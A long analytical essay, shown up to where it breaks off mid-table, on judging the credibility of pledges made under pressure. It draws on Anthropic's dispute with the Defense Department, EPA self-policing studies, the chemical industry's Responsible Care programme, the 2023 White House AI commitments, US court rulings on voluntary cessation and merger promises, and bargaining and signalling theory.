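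The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to comply. If it refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, everyone affiliated with the Department and all other agencies. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the two restrictions.

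Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused two days later. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) argued that current AI is not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law has not caught up with what AI can do with data the government can already buy. He accepted that the Department could choose another supplier and offered to help with the move. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department went ahead with the designation. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

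The Department holds that the armed forces answer to the law and to elected leaders, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. According to Lawfare's summary of the case, the government also said it distrusted the company and feared undisclosed guardrails in its products. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful uses.

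The courts have split. In August the district court in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. It held that the Department could pick another vendor but could not punish Anthropic. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. Reuters reported that the majority thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause operations to fail. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted in late November that the court probably would.

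The refusal is informative regardless of who was right about military AI. Anthropic had adopted the two limits before the Department objected to them, and it kept them after hearing exactly what the consequences might be. A company that did not want the limits would very probably have given them up. The Department's worry about interrupted operations also makes sense only if Anthropic takes its limits seriously.

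Still, the refusal is better evidence about those two limits than about Anthropic's promises in general. The company gave up most of its other restrictions on military use under the same pressure, and in the same month it dropped the promise in its safety framework to pause unilaterally. Some of the pressure also favoured refusing. Amodei had argued publicly for firm limits in January, so giving way would have been embarrassing, and users moved to Claude when OpenAI took over the work.

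Willingness does not make the limits effective, either. The court found that they exist only in the contract. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot directly see how the Department uses its models.

### Where the argument can mislead

The least secure step in the calculation is treating a refusal under pressure as bad news. Lawyers often advise clients in a dispute not to promise anything an opponent could later quote as an admission. A company that takes promises seriously may also be slower to sign a badly drafted one, because it intends to do what the text says. If willing companies refused as often as unwilling ones (15%), a refusal would leave the estimate at 40%. If 25% of willing companies refused, a refusal would raise the estimate to 53%.

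In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people who hold back lose the most reputation when valid excuses are rare. To choose between these figures, it may therefore help to ask whether the company had a good excuse and whether its behaviour fits that excuse. A company that declines to sign but already runs the tests, or sends back a tighter draft, looks quite different from one that simply declines.

Regulators mostly go after companies they already suspect, so the right starting point for a company under investigation may be 20% rather than 40%. A pledge under heavy pressure then raises the chance to only 22%. That figure is low almost entirely because of whatever attracted the regulator, rather than the timing of the pledge. Someone who has already marked a company down because of a lawsuit shouldn't mark it down again for promising to reform during the lawsuit. When the pressure covers a whole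 industry, as it did before the White House accord of September 2026, it is little evidence about any one signatory, and the starting point can stay at 40%.

The calculation also assumes that a company is either willing or unwilling and stays that way, but people within a company disagree. Before a forced pledge, a safety team may have spent years asking for a testing budget. Afterwards, it can show the finance department the pledge and a deadline that the board has approved. Although the pledge was poor evidence of the company's willingness when it was signed, it may make the company more willing a year later.

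Pressure can also work the other way. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study of day-care centres in which parents came late more often after a fine for lateness was introduced, and experiments in which people worked less hard under contracts that specified fines. Companies may not respond as these individuals did, but managers who come to see safety as a condition of settling a case could well stop doing safety work that nobody required. Outsiders can judge how a particular company is responding by looking at who is in charge of carrying out the pledge, whether that person wanted it beforehand, and whether they have staff, money and access to the board.

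## Field evidence on promises made under threat

The previous section relied on invented percentages. Estimating real ones would require data on many companies that made the same promise under different degrees of pressure, including which of them later kept it. Nobody has such data for AI companies. The closest substitute comes from air pollution regulation in the United States, where thousands of industrial facilities made much the same promise to a regulator that kept inspecting them.

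### A promise to look for one's own violations

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its Audit Policy. A facility that discovered it was breaking an environmental rule could have the penalty reduced or waived if it reported the violation within 21 days, fixed the problem within 60 days in most cases, and committed to checking itself systematically from then on. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, count nearly 3,500 facilities that disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

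Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, then looked at which facilities had followed through on their promises. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act, and compared those that had disclosed violations and promised to police themselves with a matched group of similar facilities that had not. One test was whether inspectors who visited later found anything wrong.

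Among facilities that came forward without a direct threat, the odds of a clean inspection (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) rose by a factor of 3.1. With that increase, a facility that used to pass half its inspections would now pass about 76% of them. Among facilities that made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions, the odds rose by a factor of 1.4, which was not statistically significant and would take the same facility only to 58%.

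It is tempting to conclude that threats ruin promises, but the numbers are too thin for that. The threatened group had only 66 facilities. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for odds, the estimate was 1.122 without a threat and 0.357 with one. Their standard errors, which indicate how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, were 0.327 and 0.684. The gap between the estimates is 0.765. If they are independent, the standard error of that gap is

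√(0.327² + 0.684²) ≈ 0.76

so the gap is about one standard error wide. Chance alone would produce one at least that large about three times in ten, even if threats made no difference.

In odds terms, the 95% range is 1.6 to 5.8 for the unthreatened facilities and 0.4 to 5.5 for the threatened ones. The study is therefore good evidence that unthreatened facilities improved, but it provides very little evidence about the threatened ones, which may have done worse than their controls or almost as well as the upper estimate for the unthreatened facilities. It mildly supports the expectation of someone who already thought, for the reasons economists give, that promises made under threat would be weaker.

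### Threat and surveillance

Heavy inspection was associated with a factor of 2.8, almost as high as the figure for facilities that faced no direct threat, so some kinds of pressure seem compatible with keeping a promise. When a regulator makes an explicit threat, it will punish the facility unless the facility makes the promise, so the threat has little effect once the promise is made. Inspectors, by contrast, keep coming after the promise and may find that nobody is carrying it out.

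Short and Toffel also found that facilities followed through better where regulators watched their competitors closely. That makes sense if managers worry about spending money on compliance when their competitors don't.

Short and Toffel's explanation is that enforcement can foster or undermine an organisation's sense that it ought to comply, and an explicit threat undermines it. A more mundane explanation is that threats draw promises from facilities that never meant to do anything. The results fit both. An outsider judging a single promise has reason to doubt one made under threat in either case, but the difference matters to a regulator. If threats weaken the sense of obligation, the regulator should make fewer of them, but if they only add insincere promises to the sincere ones, their only harm is to make the sincere ones harder to identify.

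The unthreatened facilities were also under some pressure. *Coerced Confessions* (2008), an earlier study of the Audit Policy, found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected or penalised them. Comparing threatened and unthreatened facilities therefore means comparing a specific threat with a general fear of getting caught. It cannot show how companies behave when they make promises without being watched.

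### What a past record adds

Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises to police themselves. This weakens the case for using self-policing to reform troubled companies, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing cannot replace ordinary deterrence.

In their companion study, Toffel and Short asked whether disclosing a violation reliably signals later conduct. They looked at accidental, one-time releases of toxic chemicals, such as from a ruptured or overfilled tank. Regular internal checks ought to prevent some of these. Their full sample matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that had not. The matched facilities were in the same industries and had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two preceding years.

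After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer releases than expected from the comparison with their controls, or roughly one fewer every three years at sites that had averaged 1.7 a year. The reduction was 23% among facilities with clean recent records and 7% among those with a recent violation or enforcement action, though the 7% could easily be chance. The difference between the two groups is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06), but it is in the same direction as Short and Toffel's result on follow-through.

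Regulators seemed to know this. They cut inspections by 23% at disclosing facilities with clean records, but made no detectable cut at the others. However, facilities report their own releases, so those inspected less often may have become less careful about reporting. Most people will also see only a summary that omits the difference between the two groups. In the abstract of the journal version, Toffel and Short (2011) report that firms that disclosed violations improved their compliance and environmental performance, without mentioning the firms' records.

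A company that voluntarily discloses a small violation has not shown much about how it would handle a large one. Disclosure should be a fairly good signal because it is risky. The facility gives the regulator proof that it broke the law, and a former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat disclosures as a red flag. But companies can choose which violations to disclose. Pfaff and Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), compared disclosed violations with those found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, more often a reporting failure and less often about emissions. This is partly by design, since the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm.

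### Promising just enough to stop a law

Regulators can threaten one facility at a time, but AI companies have more often faced the prospect of an industry-wide law. Two economic models of that situation predict that companies will offer about as much as it takes to prevent the law.

In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) have a company and a regulator bargain over a voluntary cut in pollution while a legislature may or may not act. Some invented numbers show how this works:

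1. A law would force a 50% cut and has a 30% chance of passing. Without a deal, the expected cut is 15%, so a regulator who cares only about pollution will accept anything above 15%.
2. Under the law, each percentage point would cost the company $1 million. The expected cost of waiting for the law is 30% of $50 million, or $15 million.
3. If the company can choose its own methods, each point costs only $600,000. For $15 million it could cut pollution by 25%, so it will accept anything below that.

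The two sides settle between 15% and 25%, depending on who bargains better. That is more than the regulator could expect by waiting, but much less than the law would have required. If the chance of a law fell to 10%, the range would drop to between 5% and about 8%.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models citizens in place of the regulator. The company moves first, and the citizens then decide whether to campaign for a law. Suppose a campaign would cost them $4 million and would certainly win the 50% cut in pollution, and each percentage point is worth $200,000 to them. If the company has already cut pollution by 30%, a campaign would gain only another 20 points, worth exactly what it costs, so they don't campaign. The company therefore cuts by only 30%. If campaigning cost $8 million, a 10% cut would be enough to prevent a campaign.

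In these models, the company cuts its pollution, and everyone may be better off for avoiding a political fight. But the models also imply that the size of a promise depends more on the strength of the threat than on goodwill, and that a company has little reason to keep its promise once the threat has faded. They also assume that the company delivers what it promised. If outsiders can't see what a company does, it may be able to forestall the law with the promise alone.

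### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry made its promise in October 1989, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership. The association was responding to the industry's poor reputation. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14% of the American public had a favourable view of the industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little about its reputation alone.

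Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste, for example, but set no amount. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for breaking the codes.

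*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. It used mandatory emissions reports to the EPA from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business.

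Members were larger and better known than other chemical firms, as one would expect if they joined to protect their reputations. They also polluted more than other firms of their size and sector. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised large reductions while improving less than firms that had not joined.

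The finding that members did worse was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. That test uses only the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it was unlikely to detect much. Members may also have counted their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The safer conclusion is that the programme produced no detectable improvement among its members. It may have helped on matters that these data do not cover, such as worker accidents.

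King and Lenox suggest that some firms joined because membership made poor performers look like everyone else and offered some protection if an accident led to a lawsuit. They contrast this with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had the backing of a government regulator. The institute twice gave its own assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

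In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later named three features of programmes that work: pressure from campaigners or a possible law, impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules. According to King, a federal report credited the study with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The association was already moving towards outside verification when the study appeared.

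### The White House commitments of 2023

Like the chemical firms, the AI companies that signed the White House commitments made a public promise while a law was possible, and they faced no sanctions or inspectors. But AI has no equivalent of the EPA's emissions data, so Wang and colleagues had to work from what the 16 signatories chose to publish.

Wang and colleagues turned excerpts from the commitments into 30 indicators, and two of them independently scored every company 0 or 1 on each. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The published abstract gives an average score of 52%, while the body of the paper gives 53%. The averages for the security of model weights differ more, at 17% and 23%. This difference is due to Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has zero for weight security in one count and full marks in the other. A single company's score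 can therefore move the average for a commitment by six percentage points.

Some of the points were easy to earn. The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated sound and images, and many companies got full marks because they made no models that produce either. Without the four indicators in this category, the overall average would be about 47%. All 16 companies also got a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to the same government consortium.

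The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended. They suggest that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better.

Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, and averaged 74%. Inflection, the only non-member, scored 37%, below the September average. If signing early were itself a sign of willingness, Inflection should have scored higher. Forum membership also earned most of the six a point for sharing information about risks, so the scores partly reflect membership itself.

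A score of 1 means that the researchers found a company document showing that the company had done what the indicator describes, whether or not the pledge was the reason. The automated part of the search went back to the start of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, and the researchers did not score a comparison group of non-signatories. King and Lenox could see that emissions were also falling at firms outside Responsible Care. For the White House commitments, there is no way to tell how much of the 53% would have happened anyway.

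A company can also score 1 despite contrary conduct. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A score of 0 is harder to interpret, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. For the commitment to public reporting, though, a company's failure to publish comes much closer to a breach. The average score on that commitment was 64%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations. The text let companies withhold details that would be irresponsible to publish, but that hardly explains why the other eleven fell short. This is probably the study's most useful result for someone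 relying on a similar pledge, because the companies kept the part that served them commercially far more reliably than the part that did not.

The commitments outlasted the Biden administration, at least on paper. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the companies' commitments. When it announced them, the Biden White House promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but it left office in January 2025. The scores only cover disclosures up to 31 December 2024, when the administration that had asked for the promises was still in power. Scoring later documents on the same 30 indicators would give a better idea of which companies needed reminders to keep their commitments.

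## How courts weigh promises made during a dispute

Judges regularly have to decide how much to trust a promise before it has been kept or broken. A defendant may stop doing what it was sued for, say it will not start again, and ask the court to drop the case. American courts have faced this request since the nineteenth century, and their rules are in effect guidance on how much to infer from good behaviour during a lawsuit.

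### Stopping after the lawsuit arrives

US federal courts may decide only live disputes, so they must dismiss a case as moot once a ruling would no longer change anything. A defendant could exploit this by stopping the disputed conduct when sued, winning a dismissal, and then starting again. Under the doctrine of voluntary cessation, a defendant who stops by choice must therefore show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to recur. Courts ask for this further evidence because defendants have good reason to stop when sued whether or not they are willing to change, so stopping is very weak evidence of that willingness.

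In an early example, Hancock, a partner at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, sat on the boards of three pairs of companies that the government considered competitors. The government said it had spent five years trying to persuade him that this was illegal before it sued. Hancock then resigned from one board in each pair and swore that he did not intend to return. In *United States v. W. T. Grant Co* (1953), Justice Tom Clark wrote for the Supreme Court that this did not make the case moot, because a defendant in Hancock's position is "free to return to his old ways".

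Yet the Court also let the trial judge refuse an injunction, an order forbidding Hancock to do it again. His promise counted in that decision, along with its apparent sincerity, how effectively he had stopped, and the nature of the past violations. The promise could help him here because the government had to prove a real danger that he would reoffend. It had not been enough to make the case moot, since that required Hancock to prove that he would not.

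Justice William Douglas dissented because he thought the bank, Lehman, mattered more than Hancock. Hancock had testified in 1940 that Lehman's "traditional practice" was to ask for a board seat when it financed a company, so the bank would still want those seats after he resigned.

The waste company Laidlaw exceeded the mercury limit in its South Carolina incinerator's permit 489 times between 1987 and 1995, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). In 1992, environmental groups gave the company the required 60 days' notice that they would sue. A suit by the state could block theirs, so Laidlaw's lawyer asked the state to sue, drafted the complaint and paid the filing fee. On the last day before the notice period expired, Laidlaw settled with the state for $100,000 and a promise to make "every effort" to comply.

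The environmental groups sued anyway, and Laidlaw exceeded the mercury limit another 13 times before the trial court gave judgment. That was far fewer than before, and the trial judge found that the company had been in "substantial compliance" since August 1992. While the case was on appeal, Laidlaw closed and dismantled the plant. The closure did not automatically end the case, because Laidlaw still had its discharge permit. The justices sent the case back to a lower court to determine whether it was "absolutely clear" that the violations would not recur.

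### Nike's covenant and the FBI's declaration

Nike met that standard with a written covenant not to sue. It had sued a small rival, Already, for allegedly copying its Air Force 1 shoe, and Already had responded by asking the court to declare Nike's trademark invalid. Four months later, Nike dropped its own claims and issued the covenant, probably to avoid a ruling that might have invalidated the trademark.

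In *Already, LLC v. Nike, Inc.*, Chief Justice John Roberts (2013) rejected Nike's argument that an enforceable promise should spare it the usual test, but held that this promise passed. Nike had "unconditionally and irrevocably" given up the right to make any claim or demand, as well as to sue, and the promise also protected Already's distributors and customers. It covered all of Already's existing designs and any future "colorable imitation" of them. Nike had persuaded the Court that no infringing shoe could fall outside this wording, so it would find it hard to argue the opposite later. Roberts treated such a shoe as imaginary, and Already never claimed to be planning one.

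The FBI gave a much weaker assurance to Yonas Fikre, an American citizen on the No Fly List, which bars people from flying to, from or within the United States. Fikre alleged that agents had questioned him about his mosque in Portland and offered to help get him off the list if he became an informant. He sued, and in 2016 the government removed him from the list without explanation. An official later declared that Fikre would not go back on the list "based on the currently available information".

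The Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) held unanimously that the government had not made Fikre's case moot by taking him off the No Fly List and declaring that it would not relist him based on current information. The declaration might mean that his past conduct was not enough to relist him, but it left open what would happen if he attended the same mosque again or refused another request to inform. The government argued that he had been off the list for years and had presumably mixed freely with other worshippers in that time. The justices replied that guesses about Fikre's behaviour could not replace an assurance about how the government would act.

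Nike won and the FBI lost because of what each could still do without breaking its word. Nike could hardly sue over any shoe that Already was likely to make, and if it tried, Already could enforce the covenant in court. The FBI could have relisted Fikre as soon as it learned something new about him without making its declaration false. A longer period of good behaviour doesn't explain Nike's win, since its covenant was less than three years old when the Court ruled, while the FBI had left Fikre alone for nearly eight. Sincerity doesn't explain it either, because Nike had an obvious tactical reason for the covenant.

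An AI company's safety framework often has the same weakness as the FBI's declaration, because it promises good conduct based on what the company knows now. Google DeepMind, for example, reserves the right to change its approach "as we gain experience".

Nike also took a risk by making the promise because, as Roberts noted, a company that lets others use its trademark too freely can weaken or even lose it. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap* stressed that the justices meant to hold Nike strictly to its promise. But some justices cautioned in a concurring opinion against treating such covenants as a way to avoid the risk of an unfavourable ruling, according to Morgan Lewis' *Already LLC dba Yums v. Nike, Inc*.

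### Evidence that a company can shape

Companies under challenge also present good conduct as evidence. American merger law forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and a company that has already made an acquisition can point out that prices have stayed low since. In *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), the Supreme Court said such evidence deserves limited weight because, if it were a defence, a company could defeat the case by behaving well while it was pending.

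General Dynamics nevertheless won, partly on evidence from after its acquisition. The government had relied on how much coal the acquired company produced, but that company had few reserves left beyond those it had promised to customers under long-term contracts. It was therefore a weaker competitor than its output suggested. A company might hold prices down for a year to impress a judge, but it is unlikely to run short of coal for that reason.

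Judge Richard Posner turned this reasoning into a more general test in *Hospital Corporation of America v. FTC* (1986), a case about a chain that had bought hospitals around Chattanooga, Tennessee. Posner wrote that evidence from after an acquisition deserves little or no weight if the party using it could have manipulated it. The test does not require proof that the party did so.

An outsider can apply this test when an AI company cites a year without incidents during a regulator's investigation. That record is weak evidence if the company could have achieved it by postponing a risky release, and stronger evidence if it came from something the company could not easily reverse, such as a supply contract or a redesigned product that customers already have.

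### Microsoft and Call of Duty

Microsoft agreed in January 2022 to buy Activision Blizzard, which publishes the Call of Duty video games, for $68.7 billion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, challenged the deal that December. The FTC feared that Microsoft, which makes the Xbox console, would withhold Call of Duty from Sony's PlayStation. Microsoft then signed ten-year agreements to supply Nintendo and five cloud gaming companies, and repeatedly offered Sony at least ten years of Call of Duty. Legal Dive reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified under oath that future versions would come to PlayStation.

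On 10 July 2023, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley (2023) refused to block Microsoft's acquisition of Activision Blizzard while the FTC's own proceedings continued. She said the scrutiny of the deal "has paid off", since Microsoft had made its commitment "in writing, in public, and in court" (PBS, *Microsoft can move ahead with $69 billion acquisition of Activision Blizzard*). The law firm WSGR took the ruling to mean that she found these commitments compelling.

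The appeal makes that reading look too simple. Judge Daniel Collins (2025), in *FTC v. Microsoft Corp*, upheld the ruling for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, without relying on the ten-year offer to Sony, which Corley had herself called "not necessary" to the result. The decision rested on what Microsoft stood to gain or lose:

- Activision's chief executive testified that Call of Duty probably earned twice as much on PlayStation as on Xbox.
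- People on different consoles play the game together, so pulling it from PlayStation would break up those groups and damage Microsoft's reputation.
- Microsoft's internal valuation of the deal counted on continued PlayStation sales.
- The FTC's expert assumed that 20% of the affected PlayStation users would buy an Xbox to keep playing. With a rate only slightly lower, the expert's own model showed Microsoft losing money.

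Microsoft's record gave the court a reason not to rely on assurances alone. When it bought the publisher ZeniMax, Microsoft had told regulators it would have strong incentives to keep ZeniMax games on other platforms. It then made future titles such as Starfield exclusive to its own platforms. In choosing a comparison, Corley looked mainly at whether Microsoft's interests were similar and gave hardly any weight to what it had said. She thought Minecraft was a better match than ZeniMax because it was already a hugely popular multiplayer game on several platforms when Microsoft acquired it, and Microsoft had kept it on all of them.

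Where those interests favored exclusivity, the court did not assume goodwill. Corley accepted that Microsoft would probably offer Call of Duty only on its own subscription service, Game Pass. Microsoft still won on that issue because Activision had long refused to put its games on any subscription service.

The *Quick Take* from the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, objected that Microsoft could afford short-term losses to pursue a longer-term monopoly. It also pointed out that the agreements with rival console makers covered Call of Duty but not other major Activision games, such as Diablo and Overwatch.

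British regulators first prohibited the merger, then approved it only after Activision agreed to transfer its cloud-streaming rights outside the European Economic Area to another publisher, Ubisoft. The transfer covered existing games and any released in the next 15 years, and Ubisoft may not license the rights exclusively to Microsoft. This arrangement was firmer than a promise of restraint because Microsoft no longer controlled who could stream the games in that market.

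Sony accepted Microsoft's offer after the FTC appealed, and the merger closed in October 2023. The 2024 and 2025 Call of Duty games came out on PlayStation the same day as on Xbox. Neither came out on a Nintendo console, although Collins describes the Nintendo agreement as covering future titles, released at the same time as on Microsoft's platforms. Without the full contract, outsiders can't tell whether this was a breach or a delay that Nintendo had accepted.

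The FTC's own complaints were about job cuts and subscription changes. In January 2024, Microsoft announced 1,900 job cuts in its gaming division, and the FTC told the appeals court that these contradicted Microsoft's assurances that it would run Activision as a largely independent business. Microsoft replied that Activision had been planning cuts before the merger. That July, Microsoft raised Game Pass prices and introduced a cheaper tier without new games on their release day. The FTC told the court that this was the kind of consumer harm it had predicted. It dropped its case in May 2025, shortly after losing the appeal.

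Microsoft kept the PlayStation promise, which matched its interests. The FTC later objected to conduct that the Call of Duty contracts did not cover, so someone who had correctly predicted only that Microsoft would honour its offer to Sony would have missed most of the FTC's complaints.

### Illumina's open offer

Illumina had much more reason to break its promise. It makes DNA-sequencing machines, and in August 2021 it bought Grail, a company developing a blood test that screens for many cancers at once. Grail's potential rivals also needed Illumina's machines, and Illumina could now gain by hindering them because it would profit from selling Grail's tests. To address this concern, Illumina published the Open Offer, a standard contract promising for-profit US cancer-test companies the same prices and access as Grail.

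Three tribunals treated the contract in three different ways. An FTC administrative judge found in September 2022 that the contract would address any competitive concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fifth Circuit Largely Upholds FTC's Order in Illumina/Grail Case*. The FTC's commissioners reversed that decision in April 2023 and ordered Illumina to undo the deal. Paul, Weiss' *Fifth Circuit Accepts Vertical Harm Theory* reports that the majority thought the contract would have to "foresee and foreclose all possible ways" in which Illumina could hurt Grail's competitors, and that it did not.

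In December 2023, the Fifth Circuit held in *Illumina v. FTC* that the FTC should have considered the offer when deciding whether the merger was illegal, not only as a possible remedy afterwards. It also held that the FTC had demanded too much of the offer. As the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), which had backed Illumina, summarised the ruling, Illumina had to show only that the merger would no longer substantially reduce competition, not that it would cause no harm to competition at all. The court agreed with the FTC on much else and sent the case back. Within days, Illumina announced that it would sell Grail, so nobody learned how well the offer would have worked.

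The commissioners' demand was legally too strict, but the worry behind it was sensible. A supplier can favour its own subsidiary through slower repairs, later access to new machines, or less helpful technical support for rivals, and a contract about prices and access may not cover all of these. Microsoft's promise didn't need as much detail because Microsoft would have lost money by withdrawing the game.

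### What moves a court

Across these cases, a promise made during a dispute fared better in court if the company could not withdraw it, if it covered the likely ways around it, if someone with a stake could sue over a breach, and if keeping it suited the company anyway. These features can partly replace each other. Nike's covenant was strong enough that its motives hardly mattered, and Microsoft's incentives were strong enough that the appeals court could ignore its offer. A promise that goes against the company's interests, like Illumina's, needs the other three features most.

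Few AI pledges have all four of these features. X's undertaking to the Irish High Court has at least two, because it is permanent and a regulator can enforce it. The White House accord of September 2026 is not permanent, and no regulator can enforce it.

### Where courts are a poor guide

Courts decide whether a party has proved its point, not how likely an event is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company will resume some practice. A plaintiff who sued over that future risk would probably fail, because a 20% chance does not make the harm likely. A company that stopped only after being sued would probably also fail if it asked for dismissal, because a 20% risk is far from making it "absolutely clear" that the practice won't resume. The Supreme Court acknowledged in the Laidlaw case that a risk can be too speculative to start a lawsuit but serious enough to keep one going. A refusal to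 dismiss is therefore not a finding that the company will probably resume the practice.

Appeals make it even harder to tell how courts weigh these promises. The Ninth Circuit considered whether Corley's conclusions about Microsoft were reasonable enough to stand, not whether it would have reached them itself, and Clark said much the same about Hancock.

Judges can also see more evidence than outsiders can. The FTC had nearly a million documents and 30 depositions in the Microsoft case, and Corley found that it had not identified a single document contradicting the promise to keep Call of Duty on PlayStation. The lack of contradictory evidence was a reason to trust that promise because the FTC had so much material to search, but it is very little reason to trust an AI company's pledge when the company has shown the public only a blog post.

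Some federal appeals courts have presumed that governments act in good faith when they say they have changed a policy, and the Fourth Circuit accepted a declaration much like the one in Fikre's case. The Supreme Court has since repeated that governments bear the same burden as private defendants. A company can still cite older decisions that accepted an agency's word, but those decisions relied on a presumption that courts never extended to companies.

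## What makes a pledge costly to break

Nike's covenant protected its rival whether or not Nike was sincere, because Nike had given up the right to sue. An outsider who doubts that a company is willing to keep a pledge has to look for a similar arrangement, one that would leave the company worse off if it broke it. Research on bargaining explains why a company might accept such an arrangement, and research on reputation explains when it might keep its word without one.

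### Gaining by giving up options

In Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer announces that he will pay only $16,000, but the seller expects him to give way. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, the buyer gets his price because he has made paying more a worse option for himself.

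Textbooks list a "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations, and Schelling (1980) explains this right as "the power to make a promise". A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders would have no way to enforce repayment. An AI company that intends to keep its pledges has a similar reason to want a real penalty for breaking them, since without one outsiders cannot tell its pledges from those of a rival that does not intend to keep them.

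The seller may be able to get the bet on the house cancelled, though. The third person collects the $5,000 only if the buyer pays too much, which the buyer won't do while the bet stands. The seller could therefore offer the third person a few hundred dollars to cancel it, and then hold out for a higher price. Whenever one party would pay a penalty to another, somebody may be able to persuade the other party to waive it. Betting with many people makes that harder, because the seller would have to make a deal with all of them.

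Another method is to take the decision away from the person under pressure. Schelling mentions universities that don't let instructors change a grade once they have recorded it, so students gain nothing by pleading. An AI company could do the same by giving an outside body the power to hold back a release, as long as the company can't change that body's instructions.

### Costs paid now and costs paid on breach

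Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by taking a public position that its own voters will punish it for abandoning, so that it suffers only if it backs down.

Lisa Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signalling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. An AI company's heavy spending on safety is some evidence that it is willing to keep its pledges. But the money is gone whether or not the company keeps its next pledge, so having spent it gives the company no reason to keep that pledge.

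In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, but everyone in the model knows how large the costs are. Outsiders seldom know what a company would lose by backing down, and sometimes the company doesn't know either, so the result is less reassuring for company pledges.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two methods differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these differences gives four kinds of cost. CSET applied all four to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The table lists CSET's examples beside the results of Quek's experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated from 0 to 6 how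 likely the threatening country was to follow through.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's example for AI | Average rating at a cost of 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Instalment | Over time, whatever it does later | Continuing verification of AI systems | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
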